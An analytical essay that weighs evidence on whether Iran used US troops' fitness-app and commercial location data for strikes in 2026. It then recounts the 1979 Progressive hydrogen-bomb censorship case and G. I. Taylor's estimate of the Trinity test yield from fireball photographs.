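The main official evidence is a written answer that Central Command gave Congress on April 14, saying it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" US personnel in the region. Wyden and the other lawmakers made the answer public in May and called it the Pentagon's first confirmation that adversaries were using such data to target US troops in an active war zone.

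Central Command's answer was narrower than that. It acknowledged receiving reports but did not confirm them, and "target or surveil" would cover spying that never led to an attack. It also did not name Iran. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, thought it fair to assume that Central Command probably meant Iran, with China and Russia as other candidates. By September, Wyden and Harrigan (2026) were writing that Central Command had confirmed that adversaries "have used" the data to target personnel, although its statement had not changed. The statement was also about commercial data, so it is not evidence that Iran used Strava profiles.

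Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, warned about troops' posts in a letter of July 28, which Reuters obtained and Air Force Times carried. He wrote that Iran could search news reports and journalists' posts that drew on soldiers' photographs and videos, and see almost at once whether its strikes had worked. One soldier had used smart glasses to record the run to a bunker during the July 17 attack and posted the video on Instagram. Cooper feared that such details could help Iran launch a second, deadlier wave.

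This is mostly a different danger from the one Sky described. Cooper was worried about Iran checking its aim after a strike, whereas the workouts might have helped it choose a target beforehand. The Daily Wire's *Iran's Latest Weapon* (2026) likewise treats Cooper's warning as separate from the reports on commercial data. Iran also had other ways to check its aim. In April, its Tasnim news agency published a satellite image of the destroyed gym at Camp Buehring. A satellite may take days to pass over or get a cloud-free view, so soldiers' videos could still have been quicker.

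Several experts believe that Iran used fitness data. One specialist in special operations told Sky that Iran was "almost certainly" using Strava to follow US troops. Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI said that people should expect an enemy to use such data in its targeting. According to Novinky's *Američané na sebe sami prozradili Íráncům nejdůležitější informace* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported in November that Iran needed only to analyze social media, fitness apps and advertising services to get a good overview of US troops' movements.

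These opinions are plausible, mainly because Strava is free to view. Iran certainly wanted such information. On July 30 its Revolutionary Guards complained that a platform had closed an account. They claimed that people in Jordan and Kuwait had been sending the account precise details of US bases and movements. An organization that asks strangers for tips is unlikely to ignore a free website. But if the tips were useful, Iran had less need of Strava.

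### The evidence against a decisive role

An anonymous US official told the Financial Times that any claim that data tracking played "a significant role" in the attacks did not match the facts. The official gave no evidence, and the denial does not rule out a small role. Another anonymous US official told the newspaper that actors linked to Iran had probably used advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. One person familiar with the matter said Iran was suspected of finding hotels that housed US staff this way. US officials therefore did not all agree, at least about purchased data.

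Iran had plenty of other information. According to news reports that Vandermeersch cites, Russia gave it intelligence on US troops, ships and aircraft, including satellite imagery. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chinese companies, some with links to China's army, were marketing AI analysis of open data on US forces. Sherman writes that one of them, MizarVision, catalogued activity at US bases and identified the position and number of particular aircraft and missile defenses. Neither account shows that Iran bought this analysis, but both show how much was available without joggers' location data. Human spotters could also watch hotels and base gates.

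The pattern of the whole campaign also makes it less likely that Iran relied on fitness data. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) carried an Associated Press investigation that used satellite images to document more than 115 strikes on 26 sites. As the headline suggests, Iran struck radars first, and finding a radar doesn't require Strava. Data from soldiers' workouts could have mattered mainly for the smaller number of strikes on places where people slept, ate or exercised, and these include the strikes that killed people.

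Even at Muwaffaq Salti, how strong the evidence from a hit is depends on how likely Iran was to attack the barracks anyway, and a barracks at a known air base is an obvious target. Suppose the probability that Iran used Strava there is 50% before considering the hit, and that Iran had an 80% chance of hitting the barracks with Strava and a 60% chance without it. These numbers are guesses for illustration. The hit then raises the probability that Iran used Strava only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

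The hotel in Bahrain looks like better evidence, because a city has many hotels. If the probability of a strike on it were 30% with Strava and 3% without, the same calculation would give 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.03), or about 91%. But a public database of government spending listed several contracts for the Crowne Plaza to provide lodging, laundry and other services to the US Defense Department. Anyone who guessed that the Navy would move its people into hotels could have looked up which ones it already used. If this raised the probability of a strike without Strava to 15%, the result would fall to about 67%.

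That is probably still too high. Sky had more than 1,300 accounts to search, and Iran and its allied militias hit several hotels, so it would not be very surprising to find one contractor who had jogged at a hotel that a missile later hit, even if nobody in Iran had ever used the app. The calculation would be fairer if Sky had picked the contractor before anyone knew which hotels Iran would strike.

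### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be an Iranian target file that listed its sources, obtained from a captured computer, an intercepted message or a defector. Strava may also have records of which accounts viewed the profiles and routes of people on the bases, and when. A burst of views from accounts linked to Iran, shortly before a strike on the same building, would be hard to explain as coincidence. If Iran bought the data, a broker's sales records could provide similar evidence, though a buyer could hide behind a front company.

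Central Command could release more information from its threat reports, such as which adversary they concerned and whether anyone connected them to a particular attack. The lawmakers asked for further details but had not received any by late May.

Researchers could look for evidence that Iran used public running data by comparing similar buildings on the same base. If Iran hit barracks with many public runs much more often than equally large and equally occupied barracks with none, that would be evidence that it used the data. But researchers would need to know which barracks were occupied, and the military will not want to tell them. The military could run a cleaner test with fake runs, the trick that exposed the Israeli bases. It could post them around an empty building and see whether Iran attacked the building.

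### Why troops were still posting runs

The Pentagon's 2018 order restricted geolocation in operational areas but did not ban phones. Central Command confirmed in April 2026 that its personnel could still use their own smartphones in the region.

Central Command's guidance of December 4, 2025, told troops to turn off geolocation "when not needed", review their privacy settings periodically and limit what they shared publicly. That wording left room for running apps, which need geolocation to measure distance. The accompanying policy tightened the restrictions as the threat level rose, and on February 28, the day the war began, the commander ordered the highest level for the whole region. Yet troops at Muwaffaq Salti resumed posting their runs in April. The strictest controls were in force by then, so the vague wording of the guidance can't explain the posts. Either the troops did not know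 the rules or nobody was enforcing them.

Enforcement should not have been difficult. The workouts were public and most carried real names, so a security officer could have searched for the base on Strava, much as Sky's reporters did, and asked the runners to stop. Perhaps few commanders thought it worth the trouble, since for years posting runs from Gulf bases had done no visible harm. Jarnecki told Bellingcat that the United States had been able to maintain control of the air and was believed to have strong air defenses in the region.

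Strava told Sky that it offered privacy controls and expected people in sensitive professions to use them. Strava gave the same defense in 2018, and it is still weak because one person who ignores the controls can expose everyone in the building.

### What Congress and the military did next

In their letter of May 28, Wyden and colleagues asked the Pentagon to disable advertising IDs on government phones and to order personnel to do the same on personal phones they took onto bases or overseas deployments. They also asked for browsers more private than Google Chrome, and for the Pentagon to help personnel in California get data brokers to delete their data. According to Central Command, government phones in its region already had personalized advertising switched off, but users could still change a related setting. The command was also moving the phones to a new management system that could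 turn off location services completely.

In July the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command confirmed in writing that they disabled advertising IDs on the devices they managed. The Air Force began disabling them on its Windows and Android devices on July 23 and finished four days later, after Congress had asked about it.

These measures make purchased data less useful, but a soldier who posts a run on Strava under a real name still reveals the location without any advertising ID. Most of the changes also apply only to government devices. In September Wyden and Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman and former special forces officer, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to check which military sites appeared in location data that federal agencies had already bought. They said that all of the data still on sale might come from the personal phones of troops and contractors. Harrigan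 was also proposing a law to stop technology companies from selling data about government employees.

Taking away personal phones would do more, because it would stop most new workouts from being posted and leave data brokers and phone networks with less to track. In July two sources told Reuters that some troops in Jordan had heard they would have to hand over their phones within days, though a third said only that commanders were considering it. Without phones, soldiers under missile attack could no longer easily tell their families that they were alive. A ban also would not remove what is already online. Governments can ask Google to blur or delete sensitive information, but in November, after months of strikes, Google Maps still labeled buildings inside all four of the bases that Bellingcat examined.

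## The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb article of 1979

In March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee stopped The Progressive, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government had asked for the order because it believed the article contained nuclear secrets. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had never worked on weapons. The government dropped the case about six months later, and the article came out in November.

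The case only partly shows that anyone could find the secret of the hydrogen bomb in a library, though people often cite it as proof. Morland had some help from insiders, and readers could infer from the lawsuit that his account was roughly right.

### Why a citizen's own idea can be secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and revised in 1954, created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. The judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979), quoted the definition. It covers "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

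The definition does not mention who produced the data, so read literally, it covers an idea about bomb design from the moment someone has it, even if that person has never seen a secret document. Lawyers call such ideas "born secret". Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes in the blog post *H-bomb headaches* (2015) that no other kind of US defense secret works this way.

The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to communicate Restricted Data if they have reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Having the idea is not a crime, but the act lets the government ask a court in advance to stop people from communicating it.

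For decades officials rarely tried to stop outsiders from publishing speculation about how bombs worked. Wellerstein describes how the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a "no comment" policy soon after its creation. The commission might privately appeal to an editor's patriotism, but it generally did not threaten prosecution. Its officials understood that telling an outsider "that is classified" would confirm the outsider's guess. Even so, they sometimes answered "no comment" to one paragraph of a manuscript but not to another, which showed the writer which paragraph mattered.

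How much a statement reveals also depends on who makes it. In early 1950 Scientific American printed an article on the hydrogen bomb by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work. A month later it was about to print one by Hans Bethe, who had worked on the secret program. The commission had several passages deleted from Bethe's article, including a basic point about fuel that Ridenour had already made. Ridenour was guessing, but a foreign reader could have taken the same point from Bethe as a report of what the secret program had found.

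### How Morland found an answer

Morland was a former air force pilot and antinuclear activist who had taken only a few science courses in college. In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* (2008), York admitted leaving out one central technological fact because it was still secret, and Morland set out to find it.

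In a talk at a law school, Morland (2005) said the search began in January 1978, when Morland asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, offered a one-sentence explanation. Morland then learned that Oak Ridge had the country's largest factory for hydrogen bomb components, which made the tip seem worth pursuing.

Morland next consulted two encyclopedias. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb, wrote the article in one, and Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had left weapons work before the invention, wrote the article in the other. Neither man had made the drawings printed with his article. The drawings in the two articles differed, and Morland could see that neither article showed a complete working bomb.

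That spring The Progressive hired Morland and provided $500 for travel, enough to visit six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components, all on unclassified guided tours. Morland joked about learning everything about the factories except what they made. Morland also interviewed experts, and recalled that of five prominent ones, none "was both helpful and knew the secret". One of the five was George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who for years had challenged graduate students to work out the secret. None had succeeded. Morland showed Rathjens a first hypothesis, nicknamed the Segmented Worm, but Rathjens did not think it would work.

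In November 1978 Morland took a second wrong hypothesis, the Keyhole, to Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. After interviewing a veteran of the wartime project there, he was about to show him the Keyhole but instead took out Teller's encyclopedia drawing and asked him to add some detail. The veteran pointed to one spot and said that something would have to go there. Morland saw at once which of the competing ideas was right and how the two encyclopedia drawings fitted together. When Morland showed him the second drawing, the veteran corrected part of it too.

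Morland put public facts together, but he learned which combination to believe from an insider's remark. His question was also clever, because someone who would never explain a secret design might still correct a mistake in an encyclopedia.

Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, sent the draft to outside reviewers, including four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons. In *Born Secret*, their book about the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall finding serious technical errors, some plausible ideas that were new to them, and none of the sizes and proportions a builder would need. They agreed that they could not tell how close Morland's drawings came to a real weapon.

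### From the restraining order to the injunction

A graduate student who had received a draft gave it to Rathjens. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish it, then sent it to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's weapons work. On February 27, 1979, the editors delivered their own copy, with a letter asking the department to check its technical accuracy. The department could not have done so without revealing information it wanted to keep secret.

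On March 2 officials met the editors and offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could appear. The editors refused, and on March 8 the government sued. The next day Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order against publishing any Restricted Data in the article. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, telephoned the editors of several large newspapers to reassure them about the case and discourage anyone else from printing the article.

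Both sides gave their evidence in written affidavits, some of them secret. Morland and the editors declined security clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish, so they could not read the secret filings or speak freely with their own lawyers. The secret part of the case centered on three concepts, which John Griffin, the department's classification director, named as separation of stages, radiation coupling and compression. Morland only learned in September, from redacted court papers, that these were the disputed concepts.

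On March 26 Warren offered the two sides a last chance to settle with the help of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which kept the ban in place while the case continued. He believed it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

### Judge Warren's reasoning

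The government argued that it could censor even public information if it became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated." Warren relied partly on a narrower finding, that the article contained some vital concepts he could not find in public sources.

He accepted that other parts had appeared in scattered sources, but thought it took skill to combine them. A writer had to recognize which facts mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses, so many people could have access to all the parts without knowing how they fit together. As an example of what a gifted outsider could do, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated an atomic bomb's power from magazine photographs.

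He also found that nobody had published the combination. Public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used.

Finally, Warren thought the article could save another country time. It might provide "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. He noted that French physicists studying nuclear chain reactions in the late 1930s had overlooked a step that later seemed elementary, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

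From this he concluded that wrongly allowing the article would be the worse mistake, because it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Wrongly stopping it would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that the government could stop a newspaper from revealing troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought this case was similar. He also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

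His point about skill is right, but it supports the government's case less than he thought. The countries that worried him would have assigned trained physicists to the problem. If an activist with a few science courses could choose the right facts, their physicists probably could too, although they might have had a harder time getting into American factories.

The count of five countries is also weak evidence. In 1979 these were the only five recognized nuclear powers, and all of them had progressed from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs. India had tested one atomic device, in 1974, and Israel was widely thought to have atomic bombs. Most other countries lacked the atomic bomb they would have needed first, so it was not a lack of the information in Morland's article that kept them from building a hydrogen bomb.

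The weakest step in Warren's reasoning was from possible harm to certain harm. He found that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, with no explanation in between. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government had never shown that such damage was sure to follow. Warren also did not estimate how likely the article was to contribute to a war. Without such an estimate, the argument about unequal mistakes could justify banning almost any article on nuclear physics.

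### The public-domain defense

The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public, citing the *Heine* ruling on public information and espionage. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne reviewers, supported them by stating that any competent physicist could reach Morland's ideas after seeing the diagram with Teller's encyclopedia article. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a selection of the affidavits published in May 1979, includes a stronger defense claim, that physicists would do so within hours.

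That seems exaggerated. A diagram looks much more revealing to someone who already knows what it is supposed to show. Lapp had written more about the hydrogen bomb than anyone else without learning the secret, and Rathjens's students had failed for years. York once told another veteran physicist, Philip Morrison, that he could probably work it out if he spent a year thinking about it. A government that wants a hydrogen bomb can devote a year to the problem much more easily than a journalist can.

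Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, was a stronger witness because he knew the real designs. Jack Rosengren, a government expert, had said in an affidavit that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the type of weapon in the US stockpile. Kidder disputed the affidavit, which he thought was misleading and partly wrong. American weapons did use the general principle in the article, but he believed Morland's version of the disputed part was more likely to mislead a bomb designer than help one.

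Kidder also wrote to Bethe, whose affidavit had impressed the judge. Morland published their ten letters, several of which had been secret, in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (2002). The letters are the most careful argument in the case about whether separate public facts amounted to a secret.

In his first letter, Kidder described a 1976 lecture tour of American laboratories by the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov. Rudakov spoke openly about a fusion energy research technique that relied on a principle from the hydrogen bomb and was classified in the United States. A trade magazine described the technique. The journal Science linked this field of research to hydrogen bombs and reported that US officials considered the lecture sensitive. Japanese scientists then published a paper that built on Rudakov's work. Kidder concluded that little if any secret was left.

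Bethe replied that the trade magazine described the technique without mentioning bombs, while Science mentioned bombs without describing the technique. Someone who read both might get the idea, he said, but would have to be "very astute". He added that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. He called Teller's encyclopedia article, Postol's main exhibit, "entirely clean".

Kidder answered on May 1 that they agreed on what each article contained but disagreed about how likely someone was to collect the articles in one place, and what that person could deduce from the whole set.

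The answer depends on the reader. Bethe was probably right that a busy physicist would not notice two magazine articles, but an intelligence service employs people to collect such articles and needs to succeed only once. Kidder's evidence that German and Japanese scientists understood the technique shows that some people outside the American program had made at least part of the connection. Bethe accepted that sophisticated countries like these might find the principle, but he worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to find it on their own.

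His best evidence that the secret mattered was France, which had excellent physicists but, by his account, needed ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. He misdated the first French test, which was in 1960, so the gap was actually about eight years. China took less than three years. France's delay suggests that a missing idea can hold a program back for years, but a determined program can apparently find it quickly, as China did.

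### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the government sued, the Argonne physicists could not tell whether Morland was right. The government's public affidavits settled the question. Bethe wrote that the manuscript, "despite a number of technical errors", correctly described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. Rosengren compared the manuscript with the US stockpile. Warren wrote in his public opinion that no correct description existed elsewhere. From this, readers could infer that Morland's was correct.

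Kidder told Bethe that Postol was so alarmed by Rosengren's affidavit that he woke Griffin at midnight on a weekend to warn him. DeVolpi and colleagues say that Postol also warned that the references in his own unclassified affidavit might lead readers to classified concepts in college textbooks, but officials ignored him.

In April the four Argonne physicists complained to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They wrote that the government had publicly confirmed something no one could have deduced from public information, and that it might have done so deliberately. Five or six weeks later the subcommittee sent their letter to the Department of Energy, which classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, then published the letter in defiance of a government order.

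To illustrate the value of such a confirmation with invented numbers, suppose a country has five plausible designs and needs two years to find out whether each one is practical. If it tries them in random order, it will find the right one on the third attempt on average, after six years. If the US government has already confirmed which design is right, it needs only two years. Warren feared that the article would save a country those four years, but much of the saving would come from the lawsuit, because the article on its own would have added one more plausible design to the list.

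The confirmation did less damage while the injunction lasted, because few people had a copy of the article. Once the magazine published the article, anyone could read it alongside the affidavits.

DeVolpi and colleagues go further and argue that without official verification the material had essentially no value to another nation. Their claim is probably too strong, since a capable laboratory could test an idea with its own calculations. The affidavits also did not confirm everything. Readers could learn from Bethe's remark about technical errors that some details were wrong, but not which ones. Morland noticed how often errors came up in the case and started a list of possible corrections.

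Classification decisions can reveal secrets in the same way without a lawsuit. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ran a contest in which people designed hydrogen bombs from public information. He sent their designs to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. The Bethe–Kidder letters include an example from 1977, when a German fusion scientist told Kidder that he knew the United States classified a certain approach and asked whether his own institute should concentrate on it or avoid it.

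A state AI program would have the same problem if a journalist published several guesses about its training methods and officials objected to only one.

### The library shelf and the Hansen letter

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report, UCRL-4725, on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. Livermore had written it in 1956, and the government had declassified it by mistake. The researcher mailed copies to newspapers. The magazine's lawyers asked Warren to lift the injunction because of this report and a similar one from 1958. He refused in June, ruling that a mistaken declassification did not make the documents public property.

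UCRL-4725 contained only cryptic references to designs and test results, with no drawings or explanations. The government argued that the report did not reveal the secret and that readers would need Morland's article to understand it. That may have been true, but in making this argument the government also pointed anyone who had the report to the article. The accidentally released report and Morland's article, which was mostly inference, each made the other more useful.

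The case reached an appeals court in Chicago in mid-September. By then most of the press, which had been cautious in March, supported the magazine. The government now argued that the First Amendment did not protect technical information, a claim that alarmed newspapers much more than the original case had.

Hansen, meanwhile, had written an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and he asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The letter included his own design, which he had made without seeing Morland's. The Department of Energy classified the letter and obtained an order to stop the Daily Californian from printing it. On September 16 another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, published it.

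The government then dropped its case against The Progressive, saying the Hansen letter had already revealed the secret. This was an odd reason, since Morland thought the letter contained obvious errors, including some that would have kept the bomb from working. If a worse description was enough to reveal the secret, the library report and six months of affidavits had probably revealed it already. Wellerstein thinks the government wanted to end the case before it lost. Withdrawing also let it avoid a ruling on whether an idea can be born secret.

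The Progressive published the article unchanged in its November issue. A month later it printed a full page of Morland's corrections. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

The law survived, though the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in a book review, calls the policy of classifying private people's work constitutionally questionable and says the government last applied it in 2001. Officials continued to object to the publication of things outsiders already knew. In 2015 the department told Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, to cut about 10% of a memoir. Ford refused and published it in full. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford find public sources, saw nothing in it that still seemed secret, and thought the department objected mainly because the writer was a former insider. The dispute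 got the book into The New York Times and probably helped it sell.

### Did the design come from public sources?

*The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) mentions that Morland used interviews with weapons scientists as well as encyclopedias. The usual summary, that he built the design out of public information, leaves out the interviews. The table separates the sources he used for the article from those he used for the later corrections.

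| Source | Used for | Was it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia drawings | Article | Yes |
| Factory tours | Article | Open to Morland, but Bethe thought a South African or Argentine would not get in |
| Remarks by the Los Alamos veteran | Article | No |
| A 1976 newspaper clipping in an anonymous envelope from a naval laboratory | Corrections | The clipping was, but the sender's assurance that it was accurate was not |
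| UCRL-4725 | Corrections | Only by mistake |
| Redacted court papers | Corrections | Yes, but they existed only because of the lawsuit |

The government suspected that Morland had received classified information, knowingly or not. The veteran's remark gives that suspicion some support, though it was only a passing comment about a published drawing. Bethe and Warren could say that some of Morland's ideas were not public without establishing where he got them. An outsider can deduce something that appears in no public source, and the born-secret rule covers such deductions.

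Both sides overstated their position. The defense was right that much of the raw material was public, but it wrongly suggested that anyone could read the answer there. The article did contain something new, as the government claimed, though much of what the government tried to suppress was inaccurate. After reading the court papers, Morland concluded that several of the disputed details were wrong. The corrected version was better, and it owed a lot to the government's mistakes and the lawsuit.

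Wellerstein writes that Morland's account became the standard picture of how hydrogen bombs work, apparently because the government's interest seemed to validate it. Without that interest, an account in an obscure magazine might have remained one amateur theory among several.

### Did the article help anyone build a bomb?

There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein notes that no country, with the possible exception of Israel, joined the thermonuclear powers during the rest of the Cold War. India claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998 and North Korea claimed one in 2017. By then similar descriptions were in many books and on the internet, so it would be very hard to show that the article made a difference.

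The lack of new hydrogen bombs is only moderate evidence that the article was harmless. Few countries could have used it, because they would have needed atomic bombs first. A country that already had them might have saved a year without telling anyone, or might have decided against hydrogen bombs for other reasons.

Wellerstein concludes that information was not the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb. A country also needs nuclear material, experience with atomic bombs, skilled people and a large industry. He argues that if one investigator without much scientific training could find the secret, it could not have been much of a barrier to a government with a nuclear program. This argument is plausible, but the help Morland got from insiders weakens it somewhat.

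The bomb designs known to have spread did so by other means. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, a talk by an arms control specialist, describes how China gave Pakistan a tested atomic bomb design in the early 1980s. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later sold the design to Libya. It was simpler than a hydrogen bomb design, but it came with engineering drawings, which Morland's article lacked. The talk still treats the design as less important than the network's uranium enrichment equipment, because making nuclear material had taken 80 to 90 percent of the effort in the American wartime project.

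Technical secrets can still be valuable. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (D'Agostino, 2021), Wellerstein doubted that the many small deletions in official documents had much effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. But he thought some explicit information did have value, and discussed the data that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy, gave the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Because Fuchs worked inside the bomb program, the Soviets had better reason to trust his data than a magazine article, at least until the US government went to court over the article.

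## Secrets calculated from published photographs

Judge Warren's example of a gifted outsider was the British physicist G. I. Taylor. In *The Formation of a Blast Wave by a Very Intense Explosion* (1950), Taylor used photographs of the fireball to estimate the energy of the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. The US government still treated the figure as classified. Eight years later, starting from a picture in a Soviet magazine, an electrical engineer working for the CIA worked out how much electricity was going to secret nuclear plants in the Urals.

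Both men used a known law to calculate a secret quantity from a visible one. The famous story about Taylor is usually told with several errors, and he was hardly an outsider.

### Why only one formula is possible

An atomic bomb releases its energy almost instantly in a very small space, driving a shock wave out through the air. For the first few hundredths of a second, the edge of the glowing fireball is the shock wave, so a photograph shows how far the wave has traveled. Taylor assumed that the size of the bomb and the pressure of the surrounding air were too small to matter. That leaves four quantities: the energy *E*, the density of the air ρ, the radius of the fireball *R* and the time since detonation *t*.

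Their units allow them to combine in only one way. Energy is measured in joules, and a joule is a kilogram times a square meter divided by a square second. Suppose that *E* equals some plain number *K* times powers of ρ, *R* and *t*. Density is the only one of the three that contains kilograms, so it must appear exactly once. Time is the only one that contains seconds, so the formula must divide by *t*². Density also brings in a division by cubic meters, and energy needs square meters, so the radius has to supply five powers of length:

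*E* = *K*ρ*R*⁵ ÷ *t*²

The result also makes physical sense. By time *t* the wave has swept up a mass of air proportional to ρ*R*³, moving at a speed proportional to *R*/*t*. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass times speed squared, so it is proportional to ρ*R*³ × *R*²/*t*², the same expression. Solving the formula for the radius shows that *R* grows as *t* to the power 2/5, which Baty and Ramsey (2021) call the two-fifths law in *On the Symmetry of Blast Waves*.

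The textbook exercise takes *K* to be 1 and uses a radius of 140 meters at 0.025 seconds, with air at 1.25 kilograms per cubic meter:

*E* ≈ 1.25 × 140⁵ ÷ 0.025² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules

A kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, is about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so this comes to some 26 kilotons.

Units alone can't show that *K* is close to 1. Deakin (2011) points out in *The First Atomic Test* that people often credit Taylor with this shortcut, but that he used a harder method. He wrote down the equations for how air moves under a shock wave and solved them approximately by hand to get *K*. *K* depends on γ (gamma), a ratio of two specific heats that describes how air responds to compression. For air at ordinary temperatures, γ is 1.4, which gives a *K* of 0.856, but nobody was sure what γ would be inside a nuclear fireball.

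### Taylor's answer and the modern one

Taylor measured the fireball's radius, *R*, in 25 pictures taken between 0.1 and 62 milliseconds after detonation. If his theory was right, *R* to the power 5/2 would grow in proportion to time. Every point except the first lay close to the predicted line. This check was important because a single photograph gives a figure for the energy whether or not the theory applies.

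Taylor's estimate of the energy still depended heavily on γ, ranging from 9.5 kilotons for a γ of 1.667 to 34 kilotons for a γ of 1.2. Very hot air should have a lower γ than cold air, but he thought radiation inside the fireball would raise the effective value. The straightness of the line suggested that the two effects roughly canceled, so he preferred a γ of 1.4, which gave 16.8 kilotons. (Deakin corrects a small arithmetic error to get 17.5.) Taylor also gave an estimate of 23.7 kilotons that ignored radiation, which he expected to be too high.

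The official figure for Trinity's yield has changed too, from 18.6 kilotons in 1945 to 21 in 1963, according to *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022). In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) analyzed 13 samples of trinitite, the glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert sand. They looked for stable atoms left by short-lived products of the explosion and estimated the yield at 24.8 kilotons, plus or minus 2.

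| Estimate | Kilotons |
|---|---|
| Textbook exercise (*K* = 1, 140 meters) | 26 |
| Taylor's preferred figure | 16.8 |
| Taylor's alternative | 23.7 |
| Official figure, 1945 | 18.6 |
| Official figure, 1963 | 21 |
| Selby and colleagues, 2021 | 24.8 ± 2 |

Taylor's estimate was within about 10% of the number the government was keeping secret. It was about a third below the best modern estimate, which is closer to the figure he rejected.

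The textbook answer looks more accurate than its inputs justify. Taylor's fitted line gives a radius of about 133 meters at 25 milliseconds, not 140, and his *K* was below 1. The air was also thinner than he assumed. Maag and Rohrer's *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* gives a temperature of 21.8°C and a pressure of 850 millibars at the time of the test, which implies a density of about 1.0 kilogram per cubic meter. With all three corrections, the formula gives only about 14 kilotons. A low answer is expected because the method misses energy that escaped from the fireball as radiation, which Taylor said he could not estimate. The method is probably best described as accurate to within a factor of two.

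Anyone can now try a different calculation with trinitite from a mineral dealer. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, bought four pieces and compared the amounts of radioactive cesium and leftover plutonium in them. They calculated a yield of 9.1 kilotons, give or take 4.5. Their method mostly detects the energy from the plutonium core and misses the contribution of the uranium around it, so this result does not contradict the higher figures.

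### Did Taylor use a picture from Life magazine?

Warren named Life as the magazine, and a colleague told Deakin the same story in the 1960s. Life did print stills of the explosion, but Taylor did not include it in his list of sources. Most of the measurements came from a report by Julian Mack, who had photographed the test. Taylor also had clearer prints of the same pictures from Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and some declassified photographs on loan from the British Ministry of Supply.

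The government had released pictures of the test early. The caption of an Army film sequence, *Expanding explosion from an atomic bomb test, New Mexico, 16 July 1945*, is dated August 29, 1945, and gives the camera's distance but not the times of individual frames. Mack's pictures were more useful because they came with a scale and exact times. The catalog entry for Mack (1947), *Semi-popular motion-picture record of trinity explosion*, gives a declassification date of July 17, 1947, but also marks the report "Official Use. Not Available", so it may have been harder to get than a magazine.

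Taylor worked out the theory long before the measurements. In 1941 the British government asked him what a nuclear bomb's blast would do, and he finished his report that June. The mathematician John von Neumann submitted a similar analysis in the United States three days later. Taylor could not publish his report until 1949. He sent the second paper, with the measurements, to the Royal Society that November, and it came out in March 1950.

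The exact yield was still secret then. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) dates its release to 1956. It lists the yield as 21 kilotons, which seems inconsistent with that date if Los Alamos adopted the figure only in 1963. Deakin repeats an account that the US Army "mildly admonished" Taylor for publishing, and Baty and Ramsey quote a later physicist's recollection that Taylor spoke of "much embarrassment" in American government circles.

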